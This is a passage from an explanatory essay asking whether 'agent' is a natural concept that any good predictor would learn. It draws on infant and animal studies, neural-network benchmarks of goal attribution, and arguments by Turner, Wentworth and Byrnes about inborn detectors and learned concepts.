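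Results on other benchmarks have been similar. *AGENT* (Shu and colleagues, 2021), developed at about the same time, includes a graph network that predicts the agent's whole route and measures surprise by how far the real route departs from the prediction. Its training and test scenes are more alike than those in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, and Gandhi and colleagues think this is why a network that copies the agent's moves did better on *AGENT*. In 2024, Li and colleagues added more tasks about agents and objects, along with a network that learns without labels. In *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025), Treger and Ullman say the results show that current networks were still limited in attributing goals.

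### Learning from a built-in cue

A learner could also begin with a single cue and learn the rest, which would place it between a network that starts with almost nothing and a planner that starts with goals. The 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman did this by detecting movers, things that set others in motion. In videos of people, the mover is usually a hand, so the cue gave the model examples of hands without anyone labelling them. People tend to look at what they are about to touch, so the point of contact then helped the model learn where a face was looking. Hein and Diepold's transformer had a similar cue by accident, since it attended only to what had changed.

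Treger and Ullman tested whether a learner that already distinguishes animate from inanimate things learns about goals more easily. They made sequences of pictures in which an actor, such as a girl or a suitcase, goes to one of two objects, and the objects then swap places. Animate actors go to the same object in its new place, while inanimate ones return to the same place. Treger and Ullman trained two copies of a system to predict whether the actor would go left or right, but gave only one copy the label "animate" or "inanimate" for each actor.

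With 320 training examples, the system with the label reached 100% and the system without it reached about 80%. Four times as many examples raised the system without the label to only 87%. In a harder version, each sequence showed how an actor behaved with one pair of objects and then gave it a new pair. After further training on unfamiliar actors, the system with the label again reached 100% and the system without it reached 65%, even though every sequence contained enough information to predict the answer.

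The label helps because the system can learn a single rule that covers every actor, instead of discovering separately that the girl follows objects, that the dog does, and that the suitcase doesn't. The system started with language models trained on human text, which might already associate "animate" with goals. But Treger and Ullman got similar results when they replaced the words with codes of zeros and ones, so the word's meaning probably doesn't explain the benefit.

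However, Treger and Ullman made the label predict every actor's behaviour perfectly, and it would be less reliable in the real world. A sleeping dog goes nowhere, and a robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger even if somebody moves the charger. Treger and Ullman also supplied the label themselves, so the experiment shows that a category like "animate" is useful to a learner that has it, but not that a learner would arrive at it alone. Networks trained on unlabelled photographs do learn much of the division between animals and objects, so a learner might get a rough version of the label from appearance and then use it to predict behaviour, without being told which things have goals.

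A similar pattern appears when researchers supply labels for states of mind. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated pedestrians walking to 24 places of six kinds. Each pedestrian had stable preferences and sometimes wrongly believed that a place was closed. One network, trained with labels for these preferences and beliefs, learned to infer them from a pedestrian's past walks and used them to predict where the pedestrian was going. It predicted destinations better than networks trained without the labels. Another network learned to infer the same preferences and beliefs but did not have to base its predictions on them, and it did about as well.

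Doering and colleagues also changed the inferred preferences and beliefs by hand. When they replaced a pedestrian's preferences with a liking for another kind of place, the predicted destinations shifted to suitable places. When they marked a place as closed in the pedestrian's beliefs, the network predicted visits to it less often, though the effect was complicated. These changes are a better test than accuracy of whether a network uses a concept, because a network could predict well from habits alone. The labels helped partly because the researchers had programmed the simulated pedestrians to choose by preferences and beliefs, and real people's choices may not follow such a simple pattern.

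### The comparison with physics

If a network fails to learn about goals, the reason may be that "agent" is an unusually human concept, or that the network is poor at learning anything from video. Tests of intuitive physics help to separate these possibilities, because solid objects certainly continue to exist when hidden, and any good predictor should learn this.

*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) trained a network on 472 hours of video from cameras that three young children wore on their heads. The network learned by predicting its own summaries of hidden parts of the video, not the pixels themselves. The paper then tested the network on IntPhys2, a benchmark of paired realistic videos, one physically possible and one impossible. In an impossible video, an object may, for example, vanish behind a screen. To get a pair right,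 the network had to have a higher prediction error on the impossible video than on the possible one.

The network scored 50% on IntPhys2, the same as guessing. A larger network trained by a similar method on more than 1.7 million hours of video scored 52%. Two others scored 53% and 54%, while people score about 96%. Earlier work had suggested that this kind of training produces an understanding of physics, but the videos in IntPhys2 are harder to follow because they include moving shadows, natural obstructions and moving cameras.

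Su and colleagues suggest that networks may need more than pictures, such as a record of the child's own movements. This resembles the argument that infants learn about goals by reaching for things. However, none of the four networks had a record of movement, so their failure cannot show that they needed one. They may have failed because of their design, or because they had too little video of children's experience, since 472 hours is less than half the time a six-month-old has spent awake. The networks' surprise scores were also nearly the same for the possible and impossible versions of a video, so a little noise could decide which was higher.

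If networks trained on video also fail to learn that objects persist, whatever the reason, their failure to attribute goals is little evidence that "agent" is a contingent concept. The natural abstraction hypothesis is about good predictors, and on this benchmark at least, the networks did not predict ordinary objects well.

A success would be more informative, but only if the network had not learned the answer from people.

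### Did the network learn the concept from people?

A sentence such as "she reached for the cup" describes an action by its goal. To predict text well, a language model has to learn when people use such sentences, so it learns something about the human concept of an agent, whether or not that concept is natural. Multimodal models, which learn from pictures and text together, have the same advantage. If one of them described Heider and Simmel's film as a fight between triangles, it might be recognising pursuit or repeating one of the many published descriptions of the film.

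Treger and Ullman compared several models of this kind with people on predicting how animate and inanimate things would behave, and found that the models had limitations that people did not. Newer models may do better. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) reports that most researchers doubt whether language models really understand other minds, and that small changes to familiar verbal tests have also made models fail. We would expect this if the models had learned how the tests usually go, although many of the models in those studies are now several years old.

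Even silent video reflects human ideas about agents. People choose what to film, just as they chose the photographs in ImageNet, and editors often cut from a face to what the person is looking at. A network that predicts the next frame of a film therefore learns partly what the film-maker thought important. The footage from the children's head cameras is unedited, but it still depends on what interests the children, because they turn their heads towards it.

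Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, point out that people design the environment they live in, which makes human-like assumptions doubly useful there. In a kitchen, for instance, hands go to handles and paths lead to things people want. A network that watched kitchens might also learn to predict where people go from the furniture, without learning that people have goals.

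The networks in the table avoid these problems because they learned only from the benchmark's own episodes. But a programmer gave every agent a goal and a way of planning routes, so the goal was a real quantity in the program that drew the videos. When a network's predictions depend on that quantity, as the video transformer's seem to, the network has recovered a goal from movement alone. This supports one part of the natural abstraction hypothesis, but artificial videos cannot test the other part, that real creatures are regular enough for the same summary to be useful.

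Better training data would again come from fixed cameras, this time in places without people, such as a pond, a reef or a forest floor. The videos should have no captions or speech. Researchers could train a second network on equally long videos of rivers, clouds and branches in the wind, which move in complicated ways but have no goals. They would give both networks the same tests with unfamiliar shapes on a grid. If only the network trained on animal videos passed, it would have learned something about goals from the animals. If both passed, the tests would be measuring something simpler, such as whether a movement is smooth or short.

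A network that passed might still have learned a rule that works only in certain cases. To check, researchers could look inside it for a quantity that represents the goal, change that quantity, and see whether the predicted route changes to match, as it did for the simulated pedestrians. If the network failed, they would first need to check whether it could predict that a fish hidden by a rock will come out on the other side, because a network that can't do this is not yet a fair test of the hypothesis.

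## What the cases share, and whether inborn means natural

Chicks and babies start with some interest in things that move like animals, whereas a network trained on videos of a pond would start with no bias toward the fish. This difference may mean that people's concept of an agent comes from evolution and not from any regularity that other learners would find, depending on what exactly the young animals start with. The table compares the nine cases by what the subjects seemed to detect, how much experience they already had, and how well the results have held up.

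| Case | What the subjects seemed to detect | In whom | Earlier experience | How well it has held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film of moving shapes | Animacy and goals | Adults | Decades | Well, with new films and in several societies |
| Chicks and newborns | Animacy cues | Chicks, human babies | None, or a film in the laboratory (chicks); hours or days (babies) | Well for biological motion, despite one contrary study of babies; one failed replication for self-propelled motion in chicks |
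| Ball and barrier | Goals, through efficient action | Infants, mostly 6 to 12 months | Months | Fairly well, in small groups with different displays |
| Reaching hand and moving box | Goals | Infants, 3 to 12 months | Months | Fairly well from about five months, less certain at three |
| Helper and hinderer | A character's helpfulness, which requires a goal | Infants, 6 to 10 months | Months | Poorly, with no preference in a study by 37 laboratories |
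| Other animals | Cues in most species tested, goals in apes, monkeys and perhaps dogs, false beliefs in apes | Apes, monkeys, dogs, birds, spiders | Often years among people | Fairly well for cues, with few and sometimes conflicting studies of goals |
| Hyperactive detection | Agents that are not there | Adults, six-month-olds | Decades or months | Threat did not reliably add false alarms, and the infant bias rests on one study |
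| Visual cortex and networks | Animal-like appearance | People, monkeys, dogs, image-trained networks | Two months or more, or over a million photographs | Well for the main division, less well for its finer structure |
| Baby Intuitions Benchmark | Goals | 11-month-olds, networks | Months, or thousands of short videos | Well for efficient paths, unevenly for preferences |

The subjects with the least experience detected only cues. All the evidence of goal detection comes from infants who had spent at least three months among people, from older animals, or from networks trained on thousands of simulated agents. The Bayesian planner needed only eight examples, but its programmers had built the concept of a goal into it.

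One explanation is that goal attribution has to be learned. Another is that researchers have not tested inexperienced animals for it. *Origins of Knowledge* (Versace and Vallortigara, 2015) divides early knowledge into attractions to particular stimuli and expectations about how the world works. The chick experiments on animacy all concern attractions. But according to the review, young chicks also have expectations about physical objects, for example that a large object cannot be hidden behind a narrow screen. An experiment might therefore find that they have expectations about goals too.

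The results also hold up less well for more demanding abilities. They hold up best for responding to a cue, less well for expecting an agent to keep its goal, and least well for judging whether someone else has helped the agent. This does not necessarily mean that the more demanding abilities are rarer, because subjects can fail a more demanding experiment in more ways, as they could in the one with the helper puppets.

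The cues also vary. Chicks approach a walking figure made of dots, whereas jumping spiders turn towards random dots. Five-month-old infants attribute a goal to a box that moves by itself, but marmosets did not seem to attribute one to a black box. Visual cortex groups a cow-shaped mug with cows because of its shape, while adults see a cardboard triangle as a bully because of how it moves. These cases suggest several detectors with overlapping targets, and it is unclear whether they all contribute to one concept.

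There is also some doubt about what counts as inborn. Hatching a chick in the dark prevents it from learning by sight, but not by ear. Versace and Vallortigara describe Gottlieb's finding that ducklings prefer their own species' calls because they heard themselves calling in the egg. In tests on hatched ducklings alone, the preference would have seemed unlearned. This problem applies less to chicks' visual preferences.

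### The argument from inborn detection

If the concept of an agent is only a contingent prior, an unprepared learner could not acquire it from experience. People would have to be born with it, so we should expect to find signs of it at birth. If the concept is natural, any good predictor could learn it, and evolution might have built it in to save time or left it to experience. Finding that people detect agents from birth should therefore count against the concept being natural.

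How strongly it counts depends on two probabilities. Say that the chance of finding inborn detection is 0.9 if the concept is contingent and 0.6 if it is natural. Both numbers are illustrative. Starting from even odds,

P(natural | inborn) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.40.

Finding inborn detection lowers the probability of the natural reading only modestly, from 50% to 40%, because that finding is fairly likely on both readings. On the same numbers, good evidence that people are *not* born detecting agents would raise the probability from 50% to 80%, since the chance of that finding is 0.4 on the natural reading and only 0.1 on the contingent one.

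The argument also treats two findings as one. The contingent reading predicts an inborn *concept* with a probability of 0.9, but chicks have shown inborn responses to *cues*. A creature could have those responses whether or not the concept is natural, because it needs to find its mother in either case. If the two readings predict inborn cue detectors equally well, finding such detectors doesn't change the odds.

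People can also learn a contingent concept from others, without being born with it. No solitary observer of nature would arrive at "Tuesday", yet nearly every child in a society with a calendar learns it. Neural networks trained on human text or video could pick up the concept of an agent in the same way. Such learning matters less for infants of a few months, who understand few words, than for the adults who watched Heider and Simmel's film.

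The best reply to the argument is that natural selection can build in a response only if the response stays useful for many generations, so an inborn response is evidence of a lasting regularity in the world. Semi-rigid motion, for example, would be useless to a chick as a cue if hens did not reliably move that way over the centuries. On this view, we should expect inborn detection when a concept corresponds to something real, and 0.6 is too low.

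But a regularity can be real and lasting yet matter to only one kind of animal. Versace and Vallortigara give the example of fruit flies, which prefer, without any prior experience, to lay their eggs on fruit containing limonene, a chemical found in citrus. This helps protect the eggs from parasitic wasps. The connection between limonene and safety has evidently been reliable, but a good predictor with no eggs to lay would have little reason to form a concept of limonene-bearing fruit. A cue's reliability over generations shows that it is informative for the animal, but not that other learners would sort the world in the same way.

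If the reply raises 0.6 to 0.8, the natural reading has a probability of 47%. If, in addition, contingent concepts can come from other people and 0.9 falls to 0.7, that probability becomes 53%. Both results are close to 50%, so inborn detection is very weak evidence for either reading.

### When evolution favours an inborn response

The probability of 0.6 is a judgement about how often evolution would build in something that an animal could have learned. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, worked out in theory when a creature does best by learning and when it does best by following a fixed rule. They found that this depends on how much conditions vary from one individual's life to another's, how long the best behaviour takes to learn, and how much time the individual has to use it.

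Their simplest model is a choice between two slot machines. One always pays 0. The other has an average payoff, μ, that stays the same for an individual's whole life but differs between individuals. It follows a bell curve centred on −1, with standard deviation σₚ. Single payoffs also scatter around μ, which makes it slower to learn. Since the uncertain machine loses on average, a creature that tries it n times expects to pay n for the information. The best number of trials, over a life of T turns, is

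n* = argmaxₙ { −n + E[(T − n) × μ × P(μ̂ > 0)] },

where μ̂ is the creature's estimate of μ after its trials. It then uses the uncertain machine for the remaining T − n turns only if the estimate is positive.

Suppose for simplicity that a single trial reveals μ exactly. If σₚ is 0.5, the uncertain machine is better in only about 2% of lives. Over 100 turns, a creature gains about 0.4 on average from knowing when to use it, which is less than the 1 it loses on the trial. The creature should never try the machine, and evolution should build in the safe choice. If σₚ is 2, the uncertain machine is better in 31% of lives and the creature gains about 39 from the information, so it should learn. But if the same creature has only three turns, it gains about 0.8 and should again not learn, even though nearly a third of individuals would have gained by switching.

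Lange and Sprekeler conclude that evolution should hard-code behaviour that works for everybody and, more importantly here, behaviour that would be well worth learning but takes too long to learn. They got similar results by training neural networks on the task, using training to stand in for evolution. Near the boundary between the two conditions, 1,000 networks that differed only in their starting values split into those that never tried the uncertain machine and those that explored and learned.

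A chick needs its mother within days of hatching, and an animal that learns by trial and error which moving things are dangerous may die before it has learned. A response to animals could therefore be inborn because learning it would take too long, even if any predictor would learn it eventually. This is a further reason to think that 0.6 is too low.

The theory also predicts which parts evolution should leave to learning. All hens walk in a semi-rigid way, so a fixed rule can detect the walk, but every chick has a different mother and has to learn to recognise her from experience. Imprinting works this way. Evolution also has to leave some things to learning because natural environments are too complex for the genome to hold everything an animal needs to know, according to *Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms* (2023).

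Prepared learning lies between a fixed response and open-ended learning, in that evolution makes some connections easier to learn than others. After falling ill, rats readily learn to avoid a taste they have recently experienced, but not a light or a sound, according to *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning*. In nature, food is much more likely than a flash of light to have made a rat ill. Dunlap and Stephens produced this kind of effect in the laboratory by pairing a nasty taste with a colour or a smell for dozens of generations of fruit flies. Versace and Vallortigara report that the results supported the idea that how reliable an association was in a species' past affects how well its members learn it.

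Infants might be prepared to learn about goals in this sense. They would find "she wants the toy" easier to learn than "she likes the left side of the table", even if they were not born expecting a hand to go after a particular toy. Woo and colleagues' three-month-olds showed no such bias, since they learned either an object goal or a place goal from a few reaches. Older infants' bias toward object goals could have matured later or come from experience.

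### Why people agree about agents

If inborn detection is poor evidence, agreement between observers may be better. In *Yes, It's Subjective, But Why All The Crabs?*, Wentworth starts from the intentional stance, on which calling something an agent is a way of modelling it, so two people can model the same thing differently without either being mistaken. He accepts this view, which explains why people sometimes disagree, and why one person may treat a colleague as pursuing a plan on Monday and as following a routine on Tuesday. But it also makes it surprising that people agree so much about what to treat as an agent, counting humans and leaving out rocks.

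Crab-like bodies have evolved several times in separate lineages. A biologist who thought that all crabs had a single crab ancestor would be puzzled by their deep differences. Once the biologist learned that the lineages were separate, the similarity would need explaining instead. In the same way, *Yes, It's Subjective, But Why All The Crabs?* argues that anyone who accepts that agency is subjective has to explain the agreement about it.

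Wentworth finds the same pattern elsewhere. If probabilities are degrees of belief, logic allows a person to think the sun is less likely to rise each time it has risen, but hardly anybody thinks this. Concepts in general also fit the pattern. A child can often work out what a word means from one to three examples, which would be impossible unless the child already divided up the world much as the speaker does. Wentworth's usual explanation is that the world contains some structure that people recognise because recognising it helps with many different goals.

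He warns that agreement has to be checked, because it may turn out to be slight, as he suspects it is for "consciousness". He also warns that people define their own concepts badly, so a researcher should ask them for examples instead of definitions. By that standard the film of moving shapes was a good test, because Heider and Simmel asked viewers what happened instead of asking them what an agent was. Nearly all the viewers described living beings.

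However, those viewers were all human, so the first explanation to try is common ancestry, as it is in biology. People share nearly all of their genes and the layout of their brains. A reader of Wentworth's post made this point by comparing agency with colour, which is subjective but looks much the same to most people because their visual systems are built alike. Human agreement about agents would then be inherited, like the similarity of crabs from a single family. People have also grown up in similar surroundings, where animals go after food and rocks do not. This is a second possible explanation, and it favours the view that "agent" is a natural concept. Studies of adults can't separate the two explanations.

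Wentworth's argument therefore needs observers that are similar for reasons other than shared ancestry, and for animacy there are some. Spiders and vertebrates probably evolved their sensitivity to biological motion separately, and artificial neural networks, which have no ancestors, learn to separate animal-like from object-like photographs. Spiders also differ from vertebrates in the deep way that matters for the crab argument, since they divide detection among several pairs of eyes.

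The evidence is thinner for goal attribution. Apes, monkeys and people probably inherited it from one ancestor, so together they count as one case. The networks that learned to predict efficient movement are a second, but programmers had written a goal into every agent they learned from. Dogs would be a third if they attribute goals and acquired the ability without human influence.

A trait can be both inherited from a common ancestor and useful. Ancestry explains how people came to have the trait, but not why their ancestors kept it. Eyes, for example, are inherited, and they detect something real. An inherited tendency to see agents would also be evidence of something in the world if it kept helping very different descendants in very different places. Evidence from a single species, such as fruit flies, falls far short of that.

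One of Wentworth's readers objected to calling agency subjective. People argued for a long time about whether heat was a fluid or a kind of motion, but heat is objective, and they disagreed only because they had not finished investigating it. The reader expects agency to be objective too, and probably to turn out to be several properties that people now treat as one. The cases fit the second prediction fairly well, since experimenters can separate self-propelled motion, animal-like appearance and the pursuit of a goal.

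### Can the genome point to a learned concept?

Another objection to inborn concepts concerns how genes could specify them. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, noticed that evolution faces a problem familiar to his field. A programmer might want to build an AI that values trees. The trained system will probably have a concept of a tree, but nobody knows before training which connections will encode it, so nobody can write code in advance that finds the concept and attaches a reward to it.

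According to Turner, the genome is in the same position. A person's knowledge of the world lies mainly in the cortex, which probably starts out with more or less random connections and gets its content through learning. The location of a particular concept varies from person to person. In people born blind, areas that normally serve vision take on other work, so even a concept's position relative to its neighbours is unreliable. Because the genome is fixed before any of this happens, it cannot specify a circuit that fires whenever the person thinks about death, a family member or being cheated.

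The genome can use signals that always occur in the same place. Retinal cells have fixed locations, so genes could wire up a crude detector for face-like patterns and connect it to pleasure. Turner infers that evolution hard-codes fairly simple things and that complicated values and biases develop from them through learning. He put the chance that several interesting mental events are directly accessible to the genome at 4%, raised it to 8% after a discussion, and later lowered it to 3%.

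Readers raised several objections, some of them good. One is that the genome might not need to specify which cells represent a concept. It could instead encode a few rough examples of the concept and have the brain search for cells that respond to all of them. For death, the examples might be the thing that follows serious illness, resembles sleep and leaves an animal unable to act. It would not matter if the concept included ghosts in one culture and not in another. Turner accepts that this could work in theory but doubts that it would in a real brain.

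Another reader proposed that evolution uses a simple inborn circuit as a stand-in for the learned concept during a critical period. Imprinting shows how this could happen. The inborn circuit responds to large moving things nearby, which for a chick are nearly always its parents, and the learned concept of the parents then takes over. The theory also correctly predicts that a chick that first meets a human or a glider may follow that instead. Turner and his collaborator Quintin Pope accept the example, but they point out that imprinting begins with things the chick can see, so it does not require the genome to locate anything among learned concepts.

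A third reply is that evolution had produced circuits for controlling the body, including those for hunger, fear and pain, long before there was a cortex. A cortex that learns to predict signals from inside the body will build its concepts around these circuits. A man with a knife triggers the fear circuits, so the concept of a dangerous man is connected to them as it forms. This reply and Turner's argument may differ mainly over what "directly" means, since in both, genes supply something simple and learning supplies the rest.

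Turner's argument counts against an inborn link to the rich, learned idea of an agent that adults have. It does not refute Biro and Leslie's proposal that infants have an inborn core notion of a goal-directed agent for their triggers to activate. The argument concerns links to concepts that the brain learns, and genes might build a small notion of a goal into some older part of the brain where the wiring is predictable. If Turner is right, evolution could have given a newly hatched chick a preference, but would have struggled to give any animal a full concept of an agent at birth.

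### How crude detectors could train better ones

People fear spiders they have only been told about and feel sorry for friends who are out of sight, so the genome has to make an animal care about learned concepts even though it cannot locate them. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint by Steven Byrnes of the Astera Institute, sketches how this might happen. Byrnes divides the brain into a "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex and starts with random connections, and a "Steering Subsystem", which includes the brainstem and hypothalamus and runs on genetically specified logic.

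The steering part contains crude sensory detectors. One might respond to small things that skitter, and so go off for a harmless centipede but miss a venomous spider that sits still. Others respond to the sight, sound, smell or touch of members of the animal's own species. When a detector fires, it causes an inborn reaction, such as a jolt of alarm, and pulls attention to whatever set it off. When a spider skitters past and triggers the alarm, the cortex is therefore mostly occupied with the spider at that moment.

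A third component, a predictor, learns to anticipate the reaction from whatever the cortex is representing at the time. A standard learning rule shows the principle. If w is the reaction that the predictor expects when the person thinks of a spider, and s is the reaction that actually occurs, then after each encounter

w ← w + α(s − w),

where α is the learning rate. With α = 0.3 and a full alarm (s = 1) each time, w goes from 0 to 0.3, then 0.51, then 0.66. After three frights, the thought of a spider produces two thirds of the alarm with no spider present. The genome has never had to know where in the cortex the concept of a spider is.

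One of Byrnes's readers asked why the predictor doesn't attach the fear to everything else in the scene, so that a person who sees a spider jump off an exercise bike in a dark basement comes to fear exercise bikes. Byrnes answered that attention moves several times a second and lands mainly on the spider, and that the bike does acquire a little fear, but too little to notice. Five such scares, involving bikes in five different places, would make it noticeable.

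Other people's feelings are a harder case, because the brainstem can't detect that a friend is angry the way it can detect something skittering. Byrnes proposes that the brain learns the concept of anger from its own anger, then uses the same concept when thinking about someone else. For this to work, learning has to stop at the right moments. When a calm person reads about a furious character, the concept of anger is active while s is 0. At a learning rate of 0.3, ten such episodes would reduce a fully learned link to about 3% of its strength. Byrnes therefore suggests that the brain learns this link only while attending to its own body, and that detecting another person briefly turns that attention away.

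Byrnes says that much of this is conjecture, and he becomes less confident as his account moves from the detectors to particular social feelings. Animal experiments support the detectors, although the evidence on faces is mixed. Some macaques raised without seeing faces still preferred to look at them, but those that Arcaro, Livingstone and colleagues found to lack face areas did not. Byrnes favours the superior colliculus as the site of the visual detectors. Researchers have also proposed it as the site of newborns' preferences, though the evidence for this is largely speculative.

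If Byrnes is right, the inborn part is separate from the concept of an agent. The detectors determine what an infant attends to and cares about. The concept comes from a general learning process in the cortex, which has no built-in knowledge of agents and forms whatever concepts help it to predict. A person could then be born with a strong interest in agents and still learn the concept as any good predictor would. An inborn detector would be no evidence that the concept was contingent, and the main question would be which concepts a general learner forms about animals once its attention is on them.

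### "Vitalistic force" and "wanting"

Byrnes answers this too, by describing a learner that constantly tries to predict what it will sense next. After it handles a rock for a while, its predictions become nearly perfect. It never learns to predict the individual specks of television static, but the specks don't matter and it soon ignores them. A live mouse keeps holding its attention and surprising it, and the best the learner can do is expect more surprises.

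Byrnes thinks learners turn this pattern into a concept, which he calls "vitalistic force". They treat surprisingness as a property of the mouse, much as people call a joke funny when the amusement is their own. A complicated machine can be just as surprising without seeming alive, as long as the observer attributes the surprise to not knowing how the machine works.

Seeing something as "wanting" an outcome lets a learner predict that outcome without predicting the movements that lead to it. Somebody watching a man drink coffee cannot foresee exactly how his hand will move, but can foresee that the coffee will end up in his mouth. This difference can be measured in bits. Suppose a cat is equally likely to take any of eight routes to its bowl, and reaches the bowl nine times in ten. An observer then has 3 bits of uncertainty about the route, but only about 0.5 bits about whether the cat will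 get there. The observer would have almost no uncertainty about how a rock on a table will move or where it will end up. A thing seems to want something when its path is hard to predict but its outcome is easy to predict.

This definition is too broad as it stands. A leaf in a gutter takes an unpredictable path to a predictable drain, but nobody thinks it wants to get there. If a brick blocks the way, the leaf stops, whereas the cat goes around it. A learner that had seen only unobstructed gutters and kitchens might confuse the two, but it would soon find that some outcomes still occur when circumstances change and others don't, and recognizing this difference is what it means to attribute a goal.

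Byrnes argues that vitalistic force corresponds to nothing in the world, and that a thing seems to have it only because an observer's most plausible model treats the thing as a source of surprise. One critic replied that surprise alone would not lead anybody to expect the vivid sense of life people get from a dog, and suggested that people model animals with a ready-made template that includes goals, emotions and memories. Byrnes answered that people see a cockroach as alive and trying to hide without attributing emotions or beliefs to it, so surprise and wanting must come first and the rest must be optional.

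The experiments support him on some points. Tremoulet and Feldman's dot looked alive when it changed speed and direction for no visible reason, which is slightly surprising. It looked less alive when a stationary rectangle at the point of change could explain the movement. Chicks went to the less predictable of two scenes. Adults thought the wolf more purposeful when it headed more directly for the sheep, as we would expect if things seem to want something when the outcome of their movement is predictable.

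Other results fit Byrnes's account of the concept badly. In the same study by Tremoulet and Feldman, a rectangle that kept its old orientation made the same unexpected turn as the dot but did not look alive to most viewers, so surprise about the path can't explain the difference. Chicks also preferred a walking hen to dots moving at random, although the random dots are harder to predict. Byrnes could fairly reply that the chicks are showing an inborn detector, not a learned concept, but then the chick experiments don't support his account either.

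The ball and the barrier are harder to explain on Byrnes's view. He treats wanting as something that belongs to unpredictable things, but the infants had watched the small ball repeat the same jump until they were bored, and they still expected it to go straight once the barrier was gone. Even when Csibra and colleagues removed the signs that the ball moved by itself, infants still seemed to attribute a goal to it. They seem to need only an outcome and an efficient way of reaching it. Byrnes could say that they learned about goals from unpredictable people and then applied the idea to a predictable ball. The benchmark networks weaken that reply, because they came to predict efficient movement with no sense of surprise beyond a number that measures error. However, they learned from simulated agents and may have learned a narrower rule.

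The claim that vitalistic force tracks nothing also seems too strong. Vitalistic force would be better described as tracking a relation between a thing and an observer of limited ability. How surprising a mouse is depends on who is watching, just as how poisonous a mushroom is depends on who eats it, and "poisonous" is still a useful word for a real relation between mushrooms and people. Animals are harder for people to predict than rocks because they carry their own supply of energy and respond to things that an onlooker may not have noticed.

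That limit matters for whether other predictors would share the concept. An observer who could measure every nerve and muscle in the mouse would no longer be surprised by what it does, and would have no use for the concept of vitalistic force. Some people expect that, similarly, predictors will stop using many human concepts as they improve. For example, someone who can't measure a spinning coin does best to give heads a 50% chance, but a powerful enough machine with good instruments could work out how the coin will land and wouldn't need the 50%.

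The concept of wanting should stay useful for longer, because even a predictor that knew the mouse's muscles in detail would need much less computation if it used the mouse's goal. Only a predictor with full measurements and computation to spare could do without the goal, and no animal or network in the nine cases is close to being one.
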